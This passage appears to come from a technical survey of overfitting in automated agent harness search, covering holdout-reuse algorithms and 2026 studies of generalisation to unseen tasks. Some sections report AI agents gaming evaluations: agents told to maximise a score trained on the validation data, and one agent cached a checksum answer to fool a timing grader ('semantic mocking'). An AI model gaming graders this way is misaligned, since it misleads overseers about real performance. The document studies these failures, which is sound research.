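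With 100 hidden labels, an attacker can use 100 random lists of guesses to build a combined list that scores about 70%, or 400 lists to build one that scores about 86%. Picking the best of 400 would give about 65%. On new labels, the combined list is still no better than a coin toss. With k submissions and n labels, the overstatement grows like √(k/n) when the attacker combines lists, but only like √(log k / n) when the attacker picks the best one.

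A harness search could do something similar unintentionally. Suppose the proposer writes rules that send each task to one of two prompts based on an irrelevant feature, such as request length. If it keeps the rules that scored well and combines them by a vote, the combination will fit the hidden tasks better than any single rule.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst consult a hidden set many times without fitting to it. In a harness search, the proposer would be the analyst, the search tasks the visible training set, and the selection set the hidden set. The operators choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and usually gives small values.

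1. The server adds noise to T, so that the proposer doesn't know the exact threshold.
2. The proposer submits a harness, and the server computes its average score on the search tasks and on the selection set.
3. The server compares the difference between the two averages with the noisy threshold plus a second, freshly drawn noise value.
4. If the difference is smaller, the server returns the score on the search tasks, which the proposer already knew.
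5. If it is larger, the server returns the selection score with noise added, reduces B by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When B reaches zero, the server stops answering.

As long as the harness does about equally well on both sets, the proposer learns only that the scores agree. The noise added to the answers makes them nearly independent of any single hidden task, a property called differential privacy. Anything the proposer computes from the answers also has this property, so a harness designed using them can't depend much on any single hidden task.

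For m queries, Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − β every answer is within τ of the true average until the budget runs out, provided the hidden set has at least on the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

examples. (This β is an error probability, unrelated to the correction in TRUST.) The number of queries enters only through its logarithm, so the server can answer a huge number of them if few reveal overfitting.

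The proven guarantee is of no practical use for agent tests. With the constants in the proof, it requires about 14 million hidden examples for answers within 10 points, 100 queries, a budget of 10 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to tight ones, but tighter ones would have to reduce that number by a factor of many thousands to make the guarantee practical. In addition, with sets as small as 100 search tasks and 100 hidden ones, luck alone makes the two averages differ by more than 7.5 points, the threshold in this example, about 29% of the time. Harnesses that have not overfit the search tasks would therefore soon use up the budget.

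Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, is closer to an acceptance rule. It answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden set, such as whether a score reaches a certain level, and adds no noise. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, and holds if one of the two answers is rare. In a harness search, the rare answer is usually the one that leads the server to keep the change.

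### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a step η, and rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so a competitor can't tell a slightly worse submission from a much worse one.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η reported improvements, however many submissions arrive. A list of when each improvement happened and what the new score was is a complete record of the answers, and it stays short even after thousands of failed attempts. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with a suitable step η, the reported best score is wrong by at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. They also show that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even if the competitors fix all their submissions in advance.

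Choosing η beforehand is difficult, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step automatically. It reports an improvement only if the gain exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two submissions on single examples. This threshold corresponds to accepting a useless change about 15% of the time, three times the usual 5%. They call the test a heuristic because it doesn't account for repeated use or for submissions designed using earlier scores.

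They tried this version against the voting attack, using 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and 8,000 others to check the results. A leaderboard that gave scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle's did, greatly overstated how well the attacker's final submission performed. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of that many random lists. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting, so the result suggests that the Ladder does little harm when no one is attacking the leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the competition needed the Ladder.

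The Ladder's protection weakens if one competitor can use several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for agents too, because a team may run ten searches in parallel on one selection set. If the searches share what they learn, the team should count them as ten accounts.

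### One bit of feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's answer to a single bit and tried it on AI agents. Their agent, Claude Opus running in Claude Code, does machine-learning research by editing a training script, training a model and submitting it. The server reports only whether the model beat the best so far on a hidden validation set, which is the selection set. A second hidden set is the final test set.

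They allow at most T submissions and K improvements, both fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score of the model at the j-th improvement then differs from its true score by at most

εⱼ = √[ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / (2n)], where Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1).

Here n is the number of validation examples, δⱼ is the share of the error probability δ set aside for the j-th improvement, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

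To prove this, Bertran and colleagues imagine fixing all of the agent's random choices beforehand, so that its behaviour depends only on the answers it receives. Each sequence of yes and no answers, chosen without looking at the validation set, then leads to one particular model. That model can't have been fitted to the validation examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and its validation score differs from its true score by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

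The real search follows one of these sequences, so if the scores are accurate for all of them at once, they are accurate for the real one. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat, so reaching the j-th improvement takes j − 1 more yeses among the other T − 1 submissions. That gives Nⱼ sequences, and adding up their failure probabilities gives the formula.

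With 50 submissions, 7 improvements, 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. It only about doubles, even though there are about 14 million possible sequences by the seventh improvement, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number.

Bertran and colleagues compared one-bit answers with exact scores on eight datasets, running each condition three times. For the five scored on accuracy, they also calculated a tighter margin, using the fact that scores near 0% or 100% vary less by chance.

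| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy with one-bit answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Judging the sentiment of short texts | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 point |
| Recognising small images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |
| Recognising images of 1,000 kinds (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
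| Generating images | 5,000 | Other measure | – |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 5,000 | Other measure | – |
| Predicting text | 5 million tokens | Other measure | – |

On all eight tasks, the agents given one-bit answers did as well as or slightly better than the agents given exact scores on the final test set. On the five accuracy tasks, the validation score differed from the final test score by 0.0 to 1.9 points, well within the margins. Bertran and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

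That is good evidence for withholding exact scores, with two reservations. First, the smallest validation set had 5,000 examples, so luck rarely decided a yes or no, but with 100 tasks it often would. Second, one-bit feedback only keeps the reported scores accurate. Useless changes can still get through by luck because any higher score counts as an improvement, so the operators also need a required margin or a test such as PACE or SGM.

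Bertran and colleagues also restricted information in the other direction. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for details about particular validation examples. A fresh agent, without access to the validation set, then tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, its model came within 5% of the original's validation score or exceeded it. Fresh agents given an empty summary only about matched the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries did convey the strategy.

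### Agents told to maximise the score

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the same model's score on the final test set. The agents had trained on the validation data, either by mixing it into the training set or in a last round of training.

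This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of reuse. The agents had a different instruction and full access to the examples, and on five of the eight datasets they had smaller validation sets. CIFAR-10's validation set, for instance, shrank from 5,000 examples to 200. Two datasets also contained deliberately wrong labels that rewarded memorising. The experiment mainly shows that these agents will use a hidden set if they can open it.

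Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation score at all 38 checkpoints where cheating occurred, and at 6 of the 64 others. Operators could test a harness the same way, by having a fresh agent rebuild the accepted changes from a few sentences and checking whether the gain survives. Restoring the working directory before each command would pass this test, while a collection of hints about particular tasks would fail because it wouldn't fit into the summary. A long but useful prompt might fail too, so a failure is a reason to inspect the changes but doesn't prove that they overfit the hidden tasks.

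### The same bound with 100 tasks

Agent tests are far smaller than the datasets in these experiments. If a selection set has 100 tasks and everything else stays the same, the formula gives a margin of 16.8 points for the starting harness, which counts as the first improvement, and 33.2 points for the seventh, which comes after six accepted changes. To be sure that the final harness beats the starting one, the operators would need to see a gain of 50 points, the sum of the two margins. With 5,000 tasks, they would need a gain of about 7 points.

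Most of this margin comes from the size of the test rather than from reuse. A single harness, fixed in advance and scored once on 100 tasks, has a margin of 13.6 points under the same inequality. Reuse with one-bit answers multiplies that margin by about 2.4. The operators would need about 4,400 tasks to reduce the margin at the seventh improvement to 5 points.

The bound covers the worst case, so the usual error is smaller. It holds only under conditions that a harness search can easily break. The tasks must be independent draws, which tasks from one repository are not. The limits T and K must be set before the search starts. The proposer must get no information about the hidden tasks except the yes-or-no answers. Error messages that reveal details of the tasks break this condition, and so does information about the tasks that the model retains from its training data. Bertran and colleagues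 acknowledge the training-data problem and suggest using datasets newer than the model.

### Why reused benchmarks have held up

In the worst case, reusing a test makes it worthless. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions about n examples if an adversary chooses each question based on earlier answers. But researchers have tuned image classifiers to the same public test sets for years, and those tests have remained informative.

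To check whether reusing test sets had led to overfitting, Recht and colleagues built new ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedures. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, accuracy was noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, so reuse was probably not the main cause of the drop. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

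The proofs depend on an analyst who combines many precise answers to exploit them, whereas the classifiers came from people who mostly wanted to know whether their latest model was better than the last. Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who uses a test only to check for clear improvements is in effect running the Ladder. Mania and colleagues (2019) add that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance.

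The size of the test set matters at least as much. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the best of 40 equally good classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 95%, would score only about half a point above that, which would be hard to detect in a replication. On 100 agent tasks with a 50% pass rate, picking the best of 40 equally good configurations can inflate the score by up to 11 points.

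Harness search meets some of the conditions for harmless reuse. Its candidates share a model and most of their code, so they make similar mistakes. Early changes often repair large faults, which show up clearly even on a small test. Operators can also limit each test's feedback to one bit, such as pass or fail.

The replications are weak grounds for trusting a selection score based on 100 tasks. Tests of harness changes are usually too small for the replications' results to carry over. An automated proposer can also try far more changes than a person would, and later in a search the remaining gains shrink until they are smaller than the noise. The argument from short descriptions doesn't cover a harness with a long memory or pages of special instructions, because such a harness doesn't fit into a short summary. A closer precedent is the automatic tuning of training settings, which Schneider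 and colleagues reanalysed on a large scale in 2025. According to Bertran and colleagues, the reanalysis found that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults. For harnesses, the direct evidence is the gap between selection and final scores, which HarnessOpt-Bench measures.

### Comparing the remedies

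Suppose the operators have 600 hidden tasks, and a search scores 50 harnesses and accepts six changes. The table gives the 95% margin for the finished harness's score under different ways of using the tasks, based on the counting argument behind the one-bit bound.

| Use of the 600 tasks | Margin |
|---|---|
| One set, exact score for every harness | 52 points |
| Six sets of 100, a new one after each acceptance | 22 points |
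| One set, keep-or-discard answers | 14 points |
| 300 tasks for selection, 300 for a single final score | 8 points, for the final score |

Giving less feedback is the easiest remedy, because it needs no extra tasks and did not reduce performance in Bertran and colleagues' experiments. The 52 points in the first row are an upper limit that few searches would come near, but the voting attack shows that reporting exact scores can make the hidden test much less reliable.

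When the server gives only one-bit answers, limiting the number of accepted changes helps more than limiting the number of queries. Testing 25 harnesses instead of 50 reduces the margin from 14 points to 12. Accepting three changes instead of six, with all 50 harnesses still allowed, reduces it to 11. The operators should therefore limit acceptances first and retire the set when the search reaches that limit. If the set is very small, even a strict query limit isn't enough. HarnessOpt-Bench allows the equivalent of four full passes through its selection set, and its smallest selection set has 36 tasks. If four equally good harnesses each had a true pass rate of 50%, the best score among them on those 36 tasks would be almost 9 points too high on average.

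Using fresh tasks after each acceptance removes the dependence on earlier decisions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires them for two reasons. First, its rule weighs gains on tasks the current agent fails against changes on tasks it handles well, and after an acceptance the stored labels describe the old agent. Second, the stored tasks helped select the new agent, so they are no longer an independent check on it. After a rejection, the operators may keep the stored tasks if these still meet the sampling conditions, but they collect new failures for every test.

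Collecting those failures takes time. If the proposer and the test each need 50 failures and the agent fails 20% of its tasks, one round uses up about 500 user requests. As the agent improves, failures become rarer and the remaining gains become smaller. Cai and colleagues calculate, for a constructed case, how many tasks and runs per task are enough for their rule to confirm a gain. When the distance to a perfect score halves, both numbers roughly quadruple, so the total number of runs grows about sixteenfold.

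They also tried a rule of this kind on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with 48 validation tasks for each of four settings. The rule accepted two of 288 proposed changes, although about a third appeared to meet the improvement target in a separate audit. Some of those apparent improvements may not have been real, because the audit used only 56 tasks per setting. However, additional runs confirmed that one change the rule had rejected did improve performance on the audit tasks.

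Dividing a fixed supply of tasks into small fresh sets is therefore a poor choice, as the second row of the table shows. Rotation is worthwhile when new tasks keep arriving. If each new set had 600 tasks, the margin would be 9 points instead of 14. An assistant with many users may have such a supply, though someone has to establish the right answers before the server can grade the tasks. According to ZayxShawn, a self-improving agent rarely has fresh labelled data. Rotation also limits the damage from unnoticed leaks, since what the proposer learned about the old tasks is of little use on the new ones.

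A final test set used once gives the most precise estimate for its size. Kaggle works this way, using one part of the hidden data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. In the photo competition, the leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used 8,400.

However, the final score comes too late to keep out a bad change, and every task reserved for it leaves one fewer for selection. Cutting the selection set from 600 tasks to 300 raises the margin for the selection score from 14 points to 19. If a team has only 100 hidden tasks and splits them evenly, even the final score has a margin of 19 points. That team may do better to choose changes on the search tasks, as HarnessBank does, and save all 100 hidden tasks for the final score.

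## What tests on unseen tasks have measured

Even a small final test set can confirm a large gain. In 2026, several harness searches gained 15 points or more on tasks not used in the search, while others gained nothing. Much of the difference comes from the starting harness. One that loses the model's finished work has more room for improvement than one that already lets the model perform as well as it can.

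### Gains that carried over to new tasks

Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (July 2026) describes a search for harness changes on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a collection of realistic legal assignments from the company Harvey. The agent receives contracts, emails and spreadsheets and must produce a document such as a memo, which a language model grades against a long list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the changes, and the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout.

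The search used 24 tasks, one from each area of legal practice, and the proposer could read their records. The acceptance rule used the same 24 tasks, so there was no separate selection set. On a final test set of 100 other tasks, the share of criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, and the share of tasks with every criterion met rose from 0% to 5.0%.

The second result is a difference of five tasks. If each task ran once under each harness, a change with no effect would produce five wins and no losses about 3% of the time. The share of criteria met is stronger evidence because one test run covers about 6,300 criteria, though criteria from the same task tend to pass or fail together. The 20-point gain in the study's subtitle is for the visible tasks, and the gain on the unseen tasks was 16.7 points.

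The gain carried over because many of the repaired faults had little to do with law. The grader reads only files in the top level of an output folder, under the exact name requested, and the agent often saved good work somewhere else. Code that moves finished documents to the right place brought the largest single improvement, from 72.8% to 79.2% on the visible tasks. Another proposed change addressed long documents, which the model had to write in several pieces. Each piece overwrote the one before, so only the last was graded.

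The acceptance rule was fairly loose. Hugging Face estimates the noise in a harness's average over three trials at 0.8 points. The difference between two such averages varies by about 1.1 points, so roughly one in five useless changes would pass the required margin of one point. A margin of three points had blocked changes that Hugging Face considered real improvements of 1.5 to 1.8 points. The final score is still a fair measure of the finished harness, but it doesn't show that every accepted change helped.

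In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used both a hidden selection set and a separate final test. They evolved harnesses for three benchmarks of company work: ITBench (40 faults to diagnose in computer systems), EnterpriseOps-Gym (103 IT service requests) and AutomationBench (100 finance tasks). They first ran the starting harness on all the tasks and recorded how it failed. Then they drew the search and selection tasks so that both sets had similar scores and kinds of failure.

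A candidate first had to fix one task the proposer chose. If it did, it ran on the selection set, where it had to either raise the mean score or tie it and pass more of the grader's individual checks. The proposer saw no texts, records or individual results from the selection set. The three searches accepted 21 changes in total.

| Benchmark | Gain on tasks used in the search | Gain on unseen tasks |
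|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark (criteria met) | 20.2 points | 16.7 points |
| ITBench | 45.0 points | 31.7 points |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 22.0 points | 15.1 points |
| AutomationBench | 23.0 points | 29.3 points |

In three of the four cases, the gain was between a sixth and a third smaller on unseen tasks than on the tasks used in the search. Some shrinkage is normal, because the search chose its harnesses by their scores on the tasks it used. On AutomationBench, the gain was larger on the unseen tasks, perhaps because their scores happened to be easier to improve.

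Each gain is less certain than its size suggests. The gain on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 15.1 points, but if half of its tasks were unseen and each ran once, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of about 9 points. The three gains together are stronger evidence than any one alone because they are all in the same direction.

### A search that gained nothing

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 selection tasks and 34 final test tasks. They ran a published search method with three models and averaged two runs. The average final test score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

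Wang and colleagues conclude that the search overfitted its tasks. A simpler explanation that also fits their results is that the search found hardly any improvements. When they used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the reported score, the evolved harness solved 69.7% on a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. With a gain of only 2.1 points on the search tasks, there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to new ones.

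The design also made a gain hard to detect. Each harness had one attempt at each of 10 selection tasks, so a single lucky pass raised its score by 10 points, and chance strongly affected which of the five harnesses was chosen. The final test had 34 tasks, too few to reliably detect a real gain of several points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that scores on Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the harness. Their starting harness had a single tool, for running shell commands, which was enough for most of the tasks the models could solve. If the remaining failures come from the model, better prompts and tools would fix few of them. On the legal tasks, by contrast, the harness was losing work the model had already done.

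### The 111 runs of HarnessOpt-Bench

HarnessOpt-Bench did find gains on Terminal-Bench, though from a weaker starting point. Its sandbox and evaluation server prevent the proposer from accessing the final test set. Ursekar and colleagues compared five proposers: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Kimi K3. Each model used two coding harnesses, its developer's own and OpenCode. Every combination ran twice on each of four benchmarks. Further runs with other coding harnesses and older models bring the total to 111.

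Each normalized gain in the table is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the search closed, averaged over two runs. The scores of the best evolved harnesses are calculated from these gains.

| | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final test tasks | 99 | 66 | 36 | 66 |
| Starting score | 34% | 46% | 24% | 0% |
| Highest gain | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
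| Lowest gain | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Resolution band | ±0.045 | ±0.066 | ±0.054 | ±0.035 |
| Best evolved harness | 76% | 72% | 46% | 49% |
| Best ready-made harness | 73% | 70% | 61% | 51% |

Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode had the highest gain on the first three benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol with its own harness had the highest on GAIA. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest gain on all four. GAIA's starting harness is a stub that doesn't work, so the gain there is the finished harness's score.

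Ursekar and colleagues scored the same candidate twice on the same tasks and used the typical discrepancy between the two scores as a resolution band. They treat differences smaller than this band as unresolved. By this standard, GPT-5.6 Terra's results on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench can't be distinguished from no gain.

The bands include the random variation from rerunning a finished harness, but not from the search or the choice of test tasks. Kimi K3 with OpenCode achieved a gain of 0.23 in one OfficeQA search and 0.59 in the other, a difference eight times the size of the band. Two searches are therefore too few to rank proposers with similar averages, and Ursekar and colleagues claim only that proposers fall into broad tiers.

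Ursekar and colleagues also ran five ready-made harnesses with the same model on the same final test tasks (last row of the table). The best evolved harness did about as well as the best ready-made one on three benchmarks, but much worse on Terminal-Bench. Within a limited budget, the searches added a good deal of ordinary engineering that the starting harness lacked, but a team could have gotten most of it by installing existing software.

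Results on EnterpriseOps-Gym were similar. StarHarness raised the score on the full benchmark from 23.3% to 43.7%, while OpenAI's coding harness Codex, which Esakkiraja and colleagues had not evolved, scored 41.7%. Reports on harness searches should therefore compare the final harness with a strong existing one as well as the starting one.

Most of the harnesses nominated in HarnessOpt-Bench scored lower on the final test than the best score seen on the selection set during their search. Ursekar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the search overfitted the selection set or the two sets differ, so they claim only that the best score seen during search is optimistic. That score may also belong to a version the proposer did not nominate, or come from a request that covered only part of the selection set, where luck has more influence.

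Better proposers seem to find improvements that hold up on new tasks. Over five successive GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA's final test rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Over five Claude Opus releases, the gain ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 and sometimes fell from one release to the next.

### Which Meta-Harness tasks were unseen

Hugging Face used the search method from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which the proposer can read the code, scores and execution records of every earlier harness. The paper reports results on several kinds of task, which differ in how closely the reported tasks resemble those used in the search.

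| Experiment | Tasks used in the search | Tasks behind the reported score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | Examples from three datasets | Other examples from the same three | 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed method |
| Classifying texts, new datasets | The same | Nine other datasets | 73.1%, against 70.2% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 250 problems | 200 other problems | 38.8%, against 34.1% without retrieved examples |
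| TerminalBench-2 | All 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 76.4%, against 74.7% for the best starting harness |

On nine new datasets, a harder test than new examples from familiar ones, the evolved harness's lead over the hand-designed method fell from 7.7 points to 2.9. Some of the improvement therefore carried over, but a large part of the original lead was specific to the datasets used in the search. The original lead also varied between datasets. The evolved harness was 16 points ahead on predicting criminal charges and 9 ahead on diagnosing diseases, but 2 points behind on a chemistry dataset.

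In the mathematics experiment, the harness looks up similar solved problems in a large collection and shows them to the model. Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points "across five held-out models", but they chose the winning harness by its scores with one of the five, GPT-OSS-20B. Only the other four played no part in the search, and their average gain was about 5.1 points. The harness therefore carries over to new models, all tested on the same unseen problems.

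The result is weaker evidence for the value of the search itself. Looking up problems with BM25, a standard keyword method, gained 3.4 points, and another standard method gained 4.0. The evolved harness beat these by 1.3 and 0.7 points. Differences that small could be due to chance on 200 problems, even when averaged over five models.

Lee and colleagues did not use held-out tasks for the TerminalBench-2 score. They acknowledge this and call the experiment a discovery problem, where the goal is to find a harness that does well on this particular benchmark. They argue that setting tasks aside would have weakened the search too much, and they checked the evolved code for text copied from the tasks. This check can find a hard-coded answer, but it cannot detect a rule that looks general and happens to suit these 89 tasks. The 1.7-point gain amounts to only one or two tasks.

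### What the hidden check itself adds

These results describe finished harnesses. They don't show whether a hidden selection set improved them, because that would require running the same search with and without one. Few experiments have made that comparison. Those with PACE and TRUST, for example, changed the acceptance rule but kept the tasks the same.

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) provides one direct comparison. Its agent, RSEA, uses a fixed model and a changing text that is placed before each task. The text contains a general strategy, a list of skills and step-by-step procedures. In each round, the agent attempts the search tasks, the same model rewrites the text, and the agent uses the new version to attempt a separate selection set.

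A version that does no worse than the current one becomes the basis for the next round. At the end, the search returns a version only if it did strictly better on the selection set than every earlier version, including the agent with no added text. If no version meets this condition, users keep the original agent.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world, without the hidden check. They chose the text by its score on the search tasks instead.

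| Version | Score on the tasks used for choosing | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | – | 63.6% |
| Chosen on the visible search tasks | 100% | 66.7% |
| Chosen on the hidden selection set | Not given | 67.3% |

Held-out selection gave no measurable improvement here, although Nguyen and colleagues call it decisive. The two evolved versions did almost equally well on the final test. If this comparison used 54 tasks with three runs each, like the paper's other comparison of components, the difference of 0.6 points is a single run out of 162. Even the version chosen without held-out selection did slightly better than the original agent. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the drop from 100% to 66.7% as severe overfitting, and it shows that the visible score was useless as an estimate.

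The check played a larger role on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Every evolved text lowered the score on the selection set, so RSEA returned the original agent. The returned agent scored 0.437 on the final test and the original scored 0.429, a difference that can only be noise because they are the same agent. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps rewriting its notes without any hidden check and scored 0.136. This suggests that unchecked notes can hurt performance, but Dynamic Cheatsheet also writes its notes differently from RSEA. Measuring what the check prevented would require running RSEA's rejected texts on the final test.

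RSEA's rule guarantees only that the chosen version did no worse on the selection set. On the final tests of two other benchmarks, RSEA scored below the original agent by one task out of 30 and one out of 60, differences that could easily be due to chance.

More comparisons of this kind would not be hard to make. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), half of the tasks guide the search. The agent also attempts the other half in every round, but the agents that improve the harness never receive the scores from that half. A researcher could use records like these to work out which changes a hidden check would have rejected, at least up to the first rejection, after which the search would have continued from a different harness.

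### How far the gains travel

Unseen tasks can closely resemble the search tasks or have little in common with them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested one harness at several levels of similarity. In each of their 36 tasks, an agent spends several hours trying to improve a piece of software or a model and receives a score from 0 to 1. Over four rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 revised the harness of an agent running on LongCat-2.0, using three tasks from the System Optimization family.

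| Tasks and model | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used in the search | 0.12 |
| The rest of the same family | 0.06 |
| The same family with another model, GPT-5.5 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated families | No clear gain |

This harness had generally worded rules for finding out what the grader rewards, trying a larger change when progress stalls, and protecting the best version so far. The measured benefit stayed within the task family, although the rules sound useful for almost any task. Li and colleagues suggest that the search needs a broader set of starting tasks. The two smaller gains are also uncertain because scores on these tasks vary a lot from run to run.

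Whether a change helps other models depends on what the change does. Hugging Face took a harness from the middle of its search and ran it with two new models on the final test set. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a relative of the original model, gained 14.4 points, while Nemotron-3 Ultra gained 0.4. For Nemotron, code that repairs malformed tool calls prevented crashes, but instructions tuned to DeepSeek hurt its performance on tasks it could already finish, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

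StarHarness improved the score of every model that Esakkiraja and colleagues tried, by 10.7 to 46.3 points. These scores cover the full benchmarks, including the tasks used in the search, so they show that the harness helps other models but don't separately measure how well those models do on unseen tasks.

Agents can also carry an exploit over to new tasks. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had agents write down lessons from one solved task and use them on new tasks from the same family. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a technique it called "semantic mocking". On a new task, which was to speed up a standard checksum calculation, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, though the calculation was no faster. The new task was unseen, but its grader could be fooled in a similar way. Keeping tasks secret does not stop an agent from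 exploiting a weakness that all the graders share.

### New abilities or steadier use of old ones

A higher score on unseen tasks can mean that the agent solves problems it never could before, or that it succeeds more often at problems it used to solve only sometimes. Both help users, but an agent that only becomes more reliable will stop improving once it consistently does everything the model is capable of.

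Repeated attempts can help separate the two. If an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the expected share of n tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts is

(1/n) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Suppose a harness change raises pᵢ, the chance of solving task i in a single attempt, from 0.2 to 0.8. The old harness would already have had an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts. If pᵢ was zero before the change, the old harness could never have solved the task, so any success is due to the change.

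Wang and colleagues report results for Terminal-Bench, where every method could use the graders' results. With five attempts per task, the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, averaged over three models. Five successive harnesses from the search, with one attempt each, together solved 79.0%, so the search solved no more tasks than repeated attempts with the original harness. An agent that kept the original harness but revised its work after each attempt solved 87.1%.

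These figures also suggest that it would be fairer to compare harness search with an agent that uses the same budget for retries. When no grader was available and the model had to pick the best of its own five attempts, it solved 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the evolved harness. However, retries use extra compute on every task, while harness search uses no more once it has ended.

Other results support this. Li and colleagues compared existing harnesses by running each model three times per task. Moving Kimi-K2.7-Code from Claude Code to its developer's harness raised its average score by 0.055, but the best-of-three score differed by no more than 0.035 between harnesses for any of the three models. On the legal tasks, the model had often done the analysis and then failed to deliver it. The failures that remained after the search looked more like a limit of the model. On one tax task, it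 still missed about 30 of the 107 criteria in every trial, mostly because its work lacked quantitative depth and exact citations.

The results most likely to show new abilities come from games. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their harness while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games without instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness and 100 once it could also write its own tools and skills. But the agents adapted each harness to the game on which it was scored, so these gains don't show whether the revisions would help on unseen games.
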